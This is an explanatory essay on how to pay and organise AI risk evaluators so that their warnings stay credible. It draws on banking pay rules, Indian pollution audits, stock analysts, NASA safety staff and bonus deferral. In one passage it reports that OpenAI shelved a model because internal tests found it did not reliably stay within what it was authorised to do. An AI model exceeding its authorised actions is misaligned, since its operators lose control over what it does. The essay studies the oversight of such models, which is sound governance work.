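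An invented example shows how much owning shares could matter. Of 100 models, 10 are dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash warns about 9 of the dangerous models and 18 of the safe ones, since false alarms do her little harm. An evaluator with shares is more reluctant to warn, and does so for 7 dangerous models and 3 safe ones. Only a third of the first evaluator's warnings are correct, compared with 70 percent of the second's.

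If executives stop a release only when they think a model is more likely dangerous than not, they will ignore every warning from the evaluator paid in cash and release all 10 dangerous models. They will listen to the evaluator who owns shares and stop 7 of the 10. But if the company has to act on any warning, it will stop 9 dangerous models with the cash-paid evaluator and 7 with the shareholder, although it will also hold up 15 more safe models with the cash-paid evaluator than with the shareholder.

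The usual reply is that a company shouldn't judge a warning by how much money the evaluator lost by giving it. She should estimate the danger as accurately as she can, and the company should respond as it had decided in advance for that level of danger. If her loyalty or her losses change the response, the company's process for managing risk is broken. That seems correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the process may be broken, and it is hard to write rules in advance that cover every result. Having a second team repeat the test is an easier way to get some of the credibility that her losses would give a warning.

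Whether owning shares makes an evaluator's warning more credible also depends on the audience. Colleagues can see that the warning will cost her as much as it costs them. Outsiders find it harder to tell what benefits the company, and some already suspect that developers talk about dangerous AI because it makes their products sound powerful. They would probably find an evaluator with no shares more believable. If an evaluator who owns shares is known to care little about money, colleagues learn less from her willingness to lose it, though they may trust her because she cares little about it.

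A related worry is that different pay would set evaluators apart from their colleagues, who may accept a painful decision more readily from someone they see as one of their own than from a member of a rival "AI safety" camp. But feeling like one of the team could also pressure an evaluator to go easy on the team's model.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its leading model. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI pays its staff heavily in stock, so the people who ran these tests and the executives who acted on them very likely had money at stake.

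The case shows that a company that pays in equity can still stop a release, but it is weak evidence about how often equity leads people to miss or play down a danger. In the example above, the evaluator with shares still warned about 7 of the 10 dangerous models, against 9 for her colleague on cash pay, so a single warning is roughly as likely whether or not equity biases evaluators. The informative cases are those in which nobody warned of a danger, and outsiders don't see them.

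This may also have been a fairly easy decision, because businesses have a reason not to buy a model that exceeds its instructions, and releasing it could have hurt OpenAI's revenue. The delay may also be short. Before Anthropic's listing in November, Zvi was already looking ahead to a version 6.2 of Astra. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that had a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

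### The rest of the staff own shares too

Even if a developer paid its evaluators in cash instead of shares, a warning that lowered the share price would still cost their colleagues money. Anthropic's employees held options and RSUs over about 2.8 billion shares before the listing. A 5 percent fall from the issue price of $83 would reduce the value of that pool by $11.6 billion, or about $2.2 million per employee. The seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so the same fall would cost each of them nearly $1 billion. An evaluator with no shares can produce unbiased evidence, but the people who decide whether to act on it could still lose a lot of money by doing so.

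The stakes are highest when a company considers pausing development altogether. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a blog post about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), argues that staff could make a pause very hard to carry out. The people who build the most advanced models would have little to do. They have high status inside the company and know its technical secrets, and they could threaten to join a competitor together. A company that expected this would be reluctant to pause. If it paused anyway and they left, they would speed up a rival that was still developing its models.

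The post suggests warning staff well in advance, planning new roles for them, and offering paid time off, perhaps for several years. One reader added that companies should pay mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, and another suggested buying back the shares that employees already own. These proposals come from outsiders, and the post opens by admitting to knowing almost nothing about how the companies govern themselves. Nobody has tested whether cash would keep researchers from leaving. Another reader doubted that paying them would achieve much for long, because rivals could train new people while the paused company's staff sat idle.

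On the day Anthropic went public, its CEO, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Zvi reads the company's prospectus as less firm. By his account, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

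### Cash, or something else

Young companies pay in shares partly because they are short of cash. This no longer describes Anthropic, which had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It then sold about 956 million new shares in its listing, raising roughly $79 billion more (Anthropic, 2026). Paying 100 evaluators $400,000 each in cash instead of stock would cost $40 million a year. Even at OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million per employee, it would cost $150 million a year.

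Matching the growth of the shares is harder. In April 2026, $400,000 would have bought about 15,400 Anthropic shares at the price in that month's employee sale. By the November listing, those shares were worth $1.28 million. An evaluator who had taken the $400,000 in cash would have ended up with about a third as much as colleagues in other departments who were awarded the same amount in shares. A researcher choosing between safety work and building models would notice the difference. The company could offer evaluators more cash to compensate, but nobody knows in advance how much would be fair, since the shares could also fall.

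A switch to cash also has to cover shares the evaluator has already been granted. Her employer could replace the $1.6 million in unvested stock with four annual payments of $400,000, each due when the stock would have vested. She would then lose nothing if the share price fell, but she would still lose the unpaid part if she left. The employer should value the stock at its average price over several months, because she may know things about the next model that investors don't.

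The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. The narrowest sensible group is the people whose findings directly inform decisions about training and release. A wider group would remove more conflicts but cost more, and it would make moving between research and evaluation more awkward. Someone who joined the evaluation team for a year would have to convert her shares first.

A fund that holds many companies' shares would let a risk evaluator share in economic growth without depending much on her employer. Jeffrey Gordon, in *Corporate Governance and Executive Compensation in Financial Firms*, explains that when a very large bank fails, it damages the whole economy, so diversified investors lose on their other shares as well. They therefore have a reason to care about harm outside the bank.

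Suppose the evaluator holds $1.6 million in such a fund, and her employer makes up 3 percent of it. A warning that cuts the employer's share price by 5 percent now costs her $2,400 instead of $80,000. If she stays silent and a disaster two years later takes 20 percent off the whole market, she loses $160,000 on the half she has not yet received. At a 2 percent chance of disaster, her expected loss from silence is $3,200, slightly more than the warning costs her. But news about one dangerous model could easily drag down other AI companies. If they make up a third of the fund and fall by 2 percent, she loses about $10,700 more. The warning then costs her about $13,100, which is more than she expects to lose by staying silent. The conflict is far smaller than if she held only her employer's shares, but cash removes it more completely.

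A more ambitious idea is to give evaluators equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and greatly benefits the world. This would reward the right outcome, but someone would have to decide whether the world had benefited enough, and evaluators might wait decades for the money. If only their own company's AI counted, the equity could also make them keener for that company to build the technology. Another option is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then give them a huge prize. Only people with other income could take that job, and anyone short of money would be easier to influence in the meantime.

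Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision because of a personal interest, works for judges because most of their cases don't involve companies they own shares in. An evaluator who owns shares in her employer has a conflict over every model it builds, so she would have to step aside from her whole job. Recusal makes more sense for occasional decisions. For example, a researcher with an unusually large holding could step aside from a release decision, and an embedded evaluator who owns no shares in the developer could take her place.

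For a small group of evaluators at a rich company, fixed cash payments look like the best of these options. They are easy to explain, cost little compared with what the company already spends, and don't require anyone to judge how AI has turned out.

### Giving the shares away

Some people keep their shares but promise to give them to charity. Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's co-founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. At the issue price, this would still leave each founder with about $4 billion.

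If the hypothetical evaluator pledged 80 percent of her $1.6 million in shares to charity, a 5 percent fall in the share price would cost her $16,000 instead of $80,000, and the charity would lose the other $64,000. How much this reduces the conflict depends on how much she cares about the charity. If she values a dollar for the charity at half a dollar for herself, the fall is as bad for her as losing $48,000 of her own. If her employer also matches the pledge share for share, the charity loses $128,000, and the fall is again as bad for her as losing $80,000.

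Cash pay wouldn't entirely solve this either. The founders' pledges alone are worth about $112 billion at the issue price, so a 5 percent fall would take more than $5 billion from the causes they support. An evaluator who wants those causes funded has a reason to hope the company does well, even if she has never owned a share. Still, someone who cares that much about doing good should also care about the harm a dangerous model might do to people, which a share price doesn't reflect.

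Anthropic's new Class E shares give employees other than the co-founders votes on limited matters but no claim on profits, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Zvi reports that employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The votes could matter because, on his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Class E expires along with the founders' special share, which ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

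This arrangement lets an employee give up wealth while keeping influence, which is attractive for someone who judges the company's models. But an evaluator paid only in cash would have no shares to pledge, so she would get few or none of these votes, while early employees with the largest holdings could pledge the most and have the most influence.

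## Does it help to set overseers' pay apart from the units they oversee?

An evaluator paid only in cash doesn't lose money when the share price falls. But if the head of the division whose models she tests also sets her pay, a finding that delays a launch could cost her a raise. Regulators have tried to prevent this conflict of interest at banks since 2009.

### The banking rule

Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, bank bonuses depended heavily on negotiations between senior managers and the heads of business units. Boards concentrated on top executives' pay and left the rest to management. This account comes from the Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), guidelines from an international body of financial authorities. Under such a system, part of a risk manager's bonus could depend on the traders she was supposed to restrain.

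The Forum said a bank should pay its control functions independently of the business areas they oversee. Control functions are units such as risk management, compliance and audit, which check other units and can object to what they do. The EU wrote this rule into Article 92 of its Capital Requirements Directive. Control staff must be paid for meeting the objectives of their own function, whatever the results of the areas they control. For example, a compliance officer who had to review a trading desk's records by June would earn the same for a good review whether the desk made or lost $50 million.

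To follow the rule, a bank has to keep several decisions about control staff's pay away from the people whose work they check. Their bonus pool can't be a percentage of trading profits, or they will lose money by stopping a profitable trade. The Forum wanted front-line staff to have no influence over how control staff's work is rated, which excludes the head of trading. The compensation committee has to oversee the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers directly, since a chief executive who wants a deal approved might otherwise punish the officer who objects. The European Banking Authority's guidelines also call for control staff to receive mostly fixed pay, which leaves less money that anyone could use to pressure them.

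Separation could also become an excuse to pay control staff badly. The Forum warned that low pay would attract weaker staff and undermine their authority. The UK's version of the rule, in the PRA Rulebook's *Control Functions*, requires banks to pay enough to attract qualified and experienced people.

A hypothetical case shows how much each decision affects an evaluator's pay. An AI developer offers her a $400,000 salary and a target bonus of $100,000. She finds a flaw that delays a model by three months. The research division misses its launch target, which cuts its bonus pool by 30 percent, and the head of research marks her down by 20 percent for being difficult. If both cuts apply, her bonus is 80 percent of $70,000, or $56,000. The last column of the table shows how much she would lose if the company had moved $80,000 of the target bonus into her salary.

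| Source of the bonus pool | Who rates her | Loss on a $100,000 bonus | Loss on a $20,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research division | Head of research | $44,000 | $8,800 |
| Research division | Head of safety | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Separate pool | Head of research | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Separate pool | Head of safety | $0 | $0 |

A larger salary reduces the loss in every row, but she still loses something unless the company separates both the pool and the rating.

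The banking rule would protect a safety evaluator less at a company with only a few products. The Forum also wanted bonus pools to follow the performance of the whole bank. This has little effect on the bonus of an officer who checks one of 50 equally profitable desks. If she stops a desk from trading for three months, the bank loses 0.5 percent of its annual profit, and a $100,000 bonus tied to profit falls by $500. But a new model might bring in 40 percent of an AI developer's profit for the year. A three-month delay would then cost the company 10 percent of its profit and an evaluator with the same bonus $10,000. A developer that adopted the rule would also need to cut the link between evaluators' bonuses and company results.

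### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody seems to have tested the banking rule on its own. The strongest evidence for the general idea comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which factories had to submit an annual environmental audit but chose and paid the auditor themselves.

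The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet factories could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about $850. Many auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

The trial covered 473 plants over two years, 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things:

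- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat fee of about $960 per audit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, they replaced the flat fee with one that depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,120 per audit, the next quarter $850 and the least accurate quarter $750.

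Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in 29 percent of readings. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when it worked under the new terms. The difference therefore can't simply come from better auditors joining the trial.

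Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from honest audits because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

This result can't be attributed to pay alone, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together and had too few plants to test each part separately. They also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. With a central fee but no re-checks, a factory could still bribe its auditor. With re-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors customers. And with random assignment but a very low fee, auditors could not afford to take the measurements.

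The size of the fee probably mattered less than its source. Duflo and colleagues estimate that auditors in the new system received about $450 more per audit than factories usually paid, but doing the work properly cost them about $550 more, so honest auditing was not more profitable on average. The accuracy bonus may also have helped, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it depends on nothing else having changed then.

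More inspections without a change in incentives achieved little. In another part of the project, the researchers raised government inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but the preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) show no significant fall in pollution. The researchers think penalties were still too remote from an inspection for factories to respond.

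An AI developer could copy the re-checks quite easily by having a second team repeat one in five of an evaluator's hacking tests and compare the results. This would catch careless work and, if her pay depended on agreement, reward accuracy instead of the number of flaws she found. But a pollution reading has a true value that someone else can measure a few days later, whereas two teams using the same list of tests could agree perfectly and both miss a danger that was not on it. An evaluator who earned more for agreement might also avoid unusual tests that were hard to reproduce.

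### Stock analysts after 2003

A closer parallel to safety staff is the stock analyst at an investment bank, whose opinions might damage her own employer's business. An analyst advises investors on which shares to buy. In the 1990s, her bank might also be hoping to earn fees by selling new shares for the companies she rated, and those fees could raise her bonus. Henry Blodget, a star analyst at Merrill Lynch, disparaged internet stocks in private emails while recommending them in public.

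In 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges over conflicts like these. They also had to separate research from investment banking. Senior management would set the research budget without input from the bankers, who lost any say in analysts' ratings or pay. An analyst's pay could no longer depend on investment banking revenue.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), by Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira, Rong Wang and Tzachi Zach, examined the settlement's effects. Before the settlement, analysts were more likely to recommend a company's shares if their bank did business with it. Afterwards this difference disappeared, but analysts remained reluctant to issue negative ratings on their bank's clients. Recommendations overall also became less informative to investors, judging by how share prices responded.

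Many things changed at once here too. The banks paid large fines, regulators were watching them, and the end of the internet boom had reduced optimism. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) came closer to isolating the cause by comparing banks inside and outside the settlement. The outside banks were subject to new industry rules that prohibited paying an analyst for a specific deal. Bias fell substantially at the banks that had settled but persisted at large banks that had not.

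This suggests that a single clause about pay is unlikely to solve the problem. A bank can obey a ban on deal bonuses and still reward a helpful analyst at the end of the year, as long as nobody writes down why. The settlement made this harder by excluding bankers from all decisions about analysts' pay, and the fines made it riskier. It is unclear from the comparison whether the exclusion or the fines mattered more.

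The settlement also took away much of the money for research. Investment banking fees had helped pay for star analysts, and Yuyan Guan and colleagues later found that stars at the affected banks became more likely to leave the profession. An AI developer might similarly lose its best evaluators if it separated their pay from the units they oversee without matching what they could earn by building models.

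### Risk officers' pay at banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied whether banks with strong risk managers took less risk. They built an index for about 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. The index covers whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covers the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its members had banking experience.

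A risk officer who earns 60 percent as much as the chief executive probably has more standing than one who earns 10 percent. Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses the next year.

Pay is only one part of the index, and high pay may be a sign of influence more than a cause of it. A cautious chief executive might hire a respected risk officer, pay her well and also avoid risky loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out such explanations statistically, but they had no experiment that raised risk officers' pay at randomly chosen banks. Their results fit the Forum's warning about paying control staff too little, but they are much weaker evidence that separating a risk officer's pay from business results makes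 a bank safer, because the index measures her pay relative to the chief executive's and not what her bonus depends on.

### Safety staff at NASA

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

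The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff stayed passive in meetings about the foam. They could not do detailed analyses of their own, so they could either accept the engineers' analysis or argue against people who almost always had more information. The shuttle program also funded the safety organisation that was supposed to check it, and the board concluded that cost and schedule pressures could easily and unintentionally influence the safety staff's deliberations.

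Individual bonuses can hardly explain this, because NASA's civil servants worked on government pay scales and most of their pay was fixed. But their department's budget depended on the shuttle program, and that budget determined how many people the department had and what they could investigate. The board recommended that NASA headquarters take direct charge of the shuttle's safety staff and fund them independently. Investigators had already called for an independent safety office after the *Challenger* disaster in 1986. NASA created one at headquarters, but the safety staff at its space centres continued to depend on program money.

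One accident can't show how much separate funding would have helped, particularly as the safety staff also lacked technical resources. But the finding suggests that an AI developer could give every evaluator a generous flat salary and still have a weak safety team. Evaluators need computing power to test a model thoroughly, so a head of research who controls how much they get can limit what they find without changing their salaries.

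Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received it. Superalignment did research and did not decide on releases, but a team of evaluators would depend just as much on computing power that others control.

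### What the EU code requires

The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of this code applies to developers of the most advanced models. Measure 8.3 commits them to promoting a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture that it lists is "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence of staff involved in systemic risk assessment" to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.

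This is much looser than the banking rule. The incentives are one item in a list of seven examples joined by "and/or", so a developer could plausibly meet the measure through other items, such as anonymous staff surveys and a good whistleblower policy. The measure does not specify who should set an evaluator's pay or prohibit tying it to a product launch.

Two neighbouring measures are more concrete. Measure 8.1 sets out a structure that a company can adopt to satisfy the code, including an executive who monitors risk and has no responsibility for research or product development, and a board committee or similar body that oversees the whole process. Measure 8.2 requires the board to check whether the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. This comes closer to the problem at NASA than Measure 8.3 does. But a board could approve a large budget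 for the safety team and still let the head of research write the safety staff's performance reviews.

### A safety team inside the company

A developer's simplest option is to put the safety team inside the research division. Evaluators then see unfinished models and can ask the people who built them why a result looks strange. But unless the company arranges otherwise, the head of research, who is responsible for the launch date, also sets the evaluators' budget and decides on their promotions.

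Alternatively, the team can report to a committee of the board. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found some support for this in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive had better share returns and profitability during the crisis. The difference might again reflect the kind of bank that chooses this arrangement, and shareholders' returns don't measure public safety.

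Anthropic's safety and risk committee is suited to overseeing the safety team because its two members are outside directors who are not responsible for product launches. Press accounts of the prospectus do not mention any role for the committee in hiring, rating or paying evaluators. Under the banking model, it would approve the safety team's budget and rate the team's head, while the compensation committee would approve the head's pay. Vas Narasimhan sits on both committees, so the two could coordinate easily.

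Members of both committees still have a financial stake in the company, though, because outside directors receive most of their pay in stock. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A revenue shortfall would lower the share price and reduce the wealth of the directors who had to back the pause.

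Anthropic has gone furthest in separating the pay of the trustees on its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company intends to insulate them from any financial interest in it. The trust holds one special share, which pays nothing and which the trustees can't sell, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

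But the trustees have only indirect influence over decisions about models. They influence the company by electing directors, and have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic announced that the trustees had appointed Narasimhan to the board, for example, but he receives stock as a director.

The trustees also have limited control over the board. The trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and nominates another, who could break a tie. Head Topics reports that the board's nominating committee must consent to this director's appointment or removal, and that the founders are likely to control the committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on it, according to KSL. So the trustees, whose pay is the most independent of the company, can't be sure of a majority without the agreement of founders who own a large share of it.

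### Who pays outside evaluators?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for outside auditors. It is unclear from public accounts of these promises who will choose and pay the evaluators and auditors, or who can dismiss them.

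Developers might pay their outside evaluators directly, as factories in Gujarat paid their auditors. An evaluation firm that got $10 million of its $15 million in revenue from one developer would be in serious trouble if that developer didn't renew its contract. Even if the firm's staff owned no shares in the developer, they might have more to lose from a harsh report than the developer's own employees would.

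The EU code defines an "independent external" evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A firm that got two-thirds of its revenue from one developer would seem to fail this test. A firm with 30 clients might pass, but there are only a handful of frontier developers to hire it.

Some evaluators avoid the problem by getting their money elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government, which pays its staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, relies on donations and has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models. Evaluators funded in these ways don't depend on developers for money, but a developer can still refuse access to an evaluator it dislikes.

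US financial auditing uses a compromise in which a listed company pays its own auditor, but since 2002 its board's audit committee has had to choose the auditor and set the fee, and a separate body inspects the auditor's work. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator also supported making companies change auditors regularly, a rule Congress did not adopt. Such a rule may not be enough, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop the false reports.

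In an AI version of the Gujarat system, six developers might each pay $20 million a year into a fund managed by an independent panel. The panel would assign evaluation teams to developers, pay them a fixed fee, and use part of the $120 million to have other teams repeat a fifth of the tests. A developer could report a security breach or a serious error, but it couldn't reject a team or reduce the team's pay. The evaluators would then have no financial reason to please the company they evaluate, although they might still want to please the panel.

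Random assignment would be much harder at AI developers than at textile plants. A pollution auditor needs about a day on site, three times a year. An embedded evaluator may need months to learn how a company trains its models, and the company has to trust her with secrets valuable to its rivals. The panel might do better to keep a team in place for two years and then assign it elsewhere. There may also be too few qualified teams, especially if developers keep hiring their members.

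Who pays the auditor matters less if nobody acts on the audit. Factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because a regulator could fine them or shut them down. The White House accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a developer that receives an honest but unwelcome audit could publish it, dispute it or ignore it.

### What separation can cost

Separating overseers from the units they oversee may keep them honest but leave them badly informed. Evaluators inside the research division hear about a new ability informally, weeks before anyone writes it up. If the company moves them to another building under another boss, they may receive only the finished model and a deadline for evaluating it. Their former colleagues might also become more careful about what they tell them.

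Suppose a research division has 10 serious problems in a year. An embedded team learns about 9 of them but reports only 6, playing down the rest because its members depend on the head of research. A separate team reports every problem it learns about. The company is better off with the separate team if that team learns about 7 problems, but worse off if it learns about only 5.

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* shows how bad it can be when safety staff lack the means to check an analysis. The shuttle's safety staff couldn't challenge one that they were unable to repeat. Independent funding would have helped them only if it had also paid for people and tools.

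A company can avoid much of this problem by separating an evaluator's pay from the research unit while she continues to work alongside the researchers. She could sit with them, attend their meetings and use their software, while the head of safety rated her work and the board approved the pool for her bonus. The banking rule covers authority and pay, and does not require risk managers to work in a different room from the traders. The analyst settlement was stricter and restricted contact between analysts and bankers. But bankers wanted to influence what analysts published and had little technical knowledge that the analysts needed, whereas evaluators need a great deal of technical knowledge from researchers.

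Someone outside the research division may find it harder to judge whether a safety evaluator does her job well. The head of research might know that she misunderstood the model, or that her most impressive finding was a colleague's. Excluding him from the rating loses this information. One solution is to let him submit factual comments, which she can see and answer, but no score. The head of safety could also ask evaluators at another company to review a sample of her work, if both companies can agree on what to keep confidential.

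Influence is harder to preserve, because an evaluator with a separate boss may miss the informal conversations in which people settle a launch date. By the time she objects, the company may have told its customers when to expect the model. It would help to guarantee her a place at release meetings and to let the head of safety take disagreements to the board. Neither measure costs much or makes her bonus depend on the head of research.

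She may depend on him in other ways. If she hopes to return to building models in two years, he is a likely future employer, so she has a reason to stay on good terms with him whoever approves her bonus now. US law requires members of an audit team to wait a year before taking a top financial job at the company they audited. A similar break would be awkward inside an AI developer, where researchers often move between teams, and it could discourage good researchers from trying evaluation work.

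## Can deferred pay make staff answer for harm that appears late?

Separating an evaluator's pay from the research division lets her deliver bad news without losing money. It doesn't help when a release looks safe in December but causes harm two years later, after the people who approved it have received their bonuses. Banks try to deal with this problem by holding back part of a bonus until mistakes have had time to come to light.

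### From award to payment

Suppose an executive who approves releases at an AI developer earns a $400,000 bonus for her work in 2026. The company pays her $240,000 early in 2027 and defers the other 40 percent, or $160,000, for four years. Once a year, the compensation committee asks the risk staff whether any problems with her 2026 decisions have emerged. If she approved a model based on a test she knew was faulty, the committee can use malus to cut or cancel the $160,000. If no problems have emerged by early 2031, she receives all of it. Under ordinary vesting, she would only have to stay at the company to receive the money. Some banks pay the deferred part in shares and add a retention period, during which the banker owns the shares but can't sell them.

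The effect of deferring pay depends on how quickly problems appear. If a hidden fault has a 10 percent chance of surfacing each year, the chance that it surfaces within four years is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. Over seven years it is 52 percent. The table shows what the executive can expect to lose if the model she approved has such a fault and the company cancels whatever it hasn't yet paid.

| Length of deferral | Chance the fault surfaces in time | Expected loss if she is paid at the end | Expected loss if she is paid in equal yearly parts |
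|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 27% | $43,000 | $30,000 |
| 4 years | 34% | $55,000 | $36,000 |
| 7 years | 52% | $83,000 | $53,000 |
| 10 years | 65% | $104,000 | $66,000 |

These sums overstate her incentive to keep testing, because she doesn't know whether the model has a fault. Suppose another month of testing would reduce the chance of one from 20 percent to 10 percent. With four years' deferral and payment at the end, the extra month saves her an expected $5,500, which is 10 percent of $55,000. If she also earns $50,000 for launching by the end of the quarter, she still has a strong financial reason to skip the extra month.

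### What banks have to do

EU law requires banks to defer at least 40 percent of the variable pay of staff whose decisions materially affect the bank's risk, and at least 60 percent when the amount is particularly high. The minimum delay has risen from three years to four, or to five for senior managers at large banks.

The UK had stricter rules until October 2025. Its minimum deferral period was seven years for senior managers and five for other important risk-takers, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and PRA joint policy reform for banks building societies* (2025). The country's two financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, then reduced both to four years. They also raised the threshold for deferring 60 percent of a bonus, rather than 40 percent, from £500,000 to £660,000.

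The regulators described the change for senior bankers as a cut from eight years to four. ISS Governance's *October 2025 UK Bankers’ Remuneration Rules Update* (2025) explains that the eight years included a retention period of six to 12 months. Senior bankers can also receive their first instalment after one year instead of three, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*.

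This earlier start matters about as much as the shorter period. Under the old rules, a senior banker with $160,000 deferred might have received it in equal yearly payments at the end of years three to seven. With the same 10 percent chance of discovery each year, a hidden fault would have cost him about $64,000 on average. If he now receives equal yearly payments at the end of years one to four, the fault costs him about $36,000 on average.

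The regulators wanted UK rules to be closer to those in other major financial centres. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, they also wanted simpler rules that would help banks attract and keep talented people and would promote competitiveness and growth. They first proposed five years of deferral for senior managers, but went further after hearing from the industry. Their reasons concern the drawbacks of long deferral, not how quickly bad decisions come to light.

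Lewis Silkin notes that banks could also apply some of the changes to bonuses they had already awarded but not yet paid. A banker who took a risk in 2023 and expected to answer for it until 2030 might therefore have received his deferred bonus sooner. An AI developer that wrote its own deferral policy could shorten the deferral period even more easily, especially if staff were threatening to leave.

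### How long should an AI developer wait?

AI developers often replace a model within months, so deferring pay for four years may seem far too long. If a fault can surface only while customers are using the model, and the company retires the model after a year, no fault can surface during the remaining three years of deferral.

Some harm can continue or first appear after a company retires a model. A thief who has copied the model can keep using it. Someone might use its advice to start work on a weapon that takes years to finish. The company might also train its next model on the old one's output and pass on a flaw that nobody had noticed. Nobody has tracked such cases for long enough to show whether it would be sensible to defer pay for two years or ten.

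Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as time passes. If someone discovers a flaw in the fifth version of a model, the executive who approved the first can argue that four other people had a chance to find it. A committee could judge responsibility more fairly if the company recorded what each person knew when approving a release.

A developer may be able to find faults sooner instead of deferring pay for longer. Evaluators' tools improve quickly, so a second team could retest every released model a year later and check whether the original evaluation had understated the model's capabilities. If retesting raised the chance of finding a hidden fault from 10 to 30 percent a year, the developer would find 51 percent of faults within two years, almost as many as it would find in seven years without retesting. It could then defer pay for two years and still learn a good deal about the quality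 of the original decision. Retesting can't reveal who has stolen a model or what they are doing with it, so it would still miss some of the longest-lasting harms.

### Why a longer delay can backfire

Deferring a bonus for longer gives the employer more evidence about an employee's work, but it also makes the bonus less attractive to the employee. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models this trade-off for a bank manager whose unseen effort reduces the risk that the bank will fail. She receives her bonus only if the bank survives until the payment date.

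In the simplest version, the risk of failure is the same every year. The strength of the incentive from a bonus of fixed size is then proportional to

t × e^(−(h + d)t)

where t is the delay in years, h is the yearly rate of failure and d is the rate at which the manager discounts money she has to wait for. The first t is there because each further year of survival says more about how well she managed the risk. The other part shrinks as the payment becomes more distant and the bank has more time to fail through bad luck.

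If h is 10 percent and d is 15 percent, the incentive is strongest when the bonus is deferred for four years. Deferring it for seven years works about as well as deferring it for two, and deferring it for ten gives 56 percent of the maximum strength. If d is 40 percent, the best delay is two years. Some people at AI developers might well be this impatient, since anyone who expects AI to transform or destroy the world within a few years has little reason to care about a payment due in 2033.

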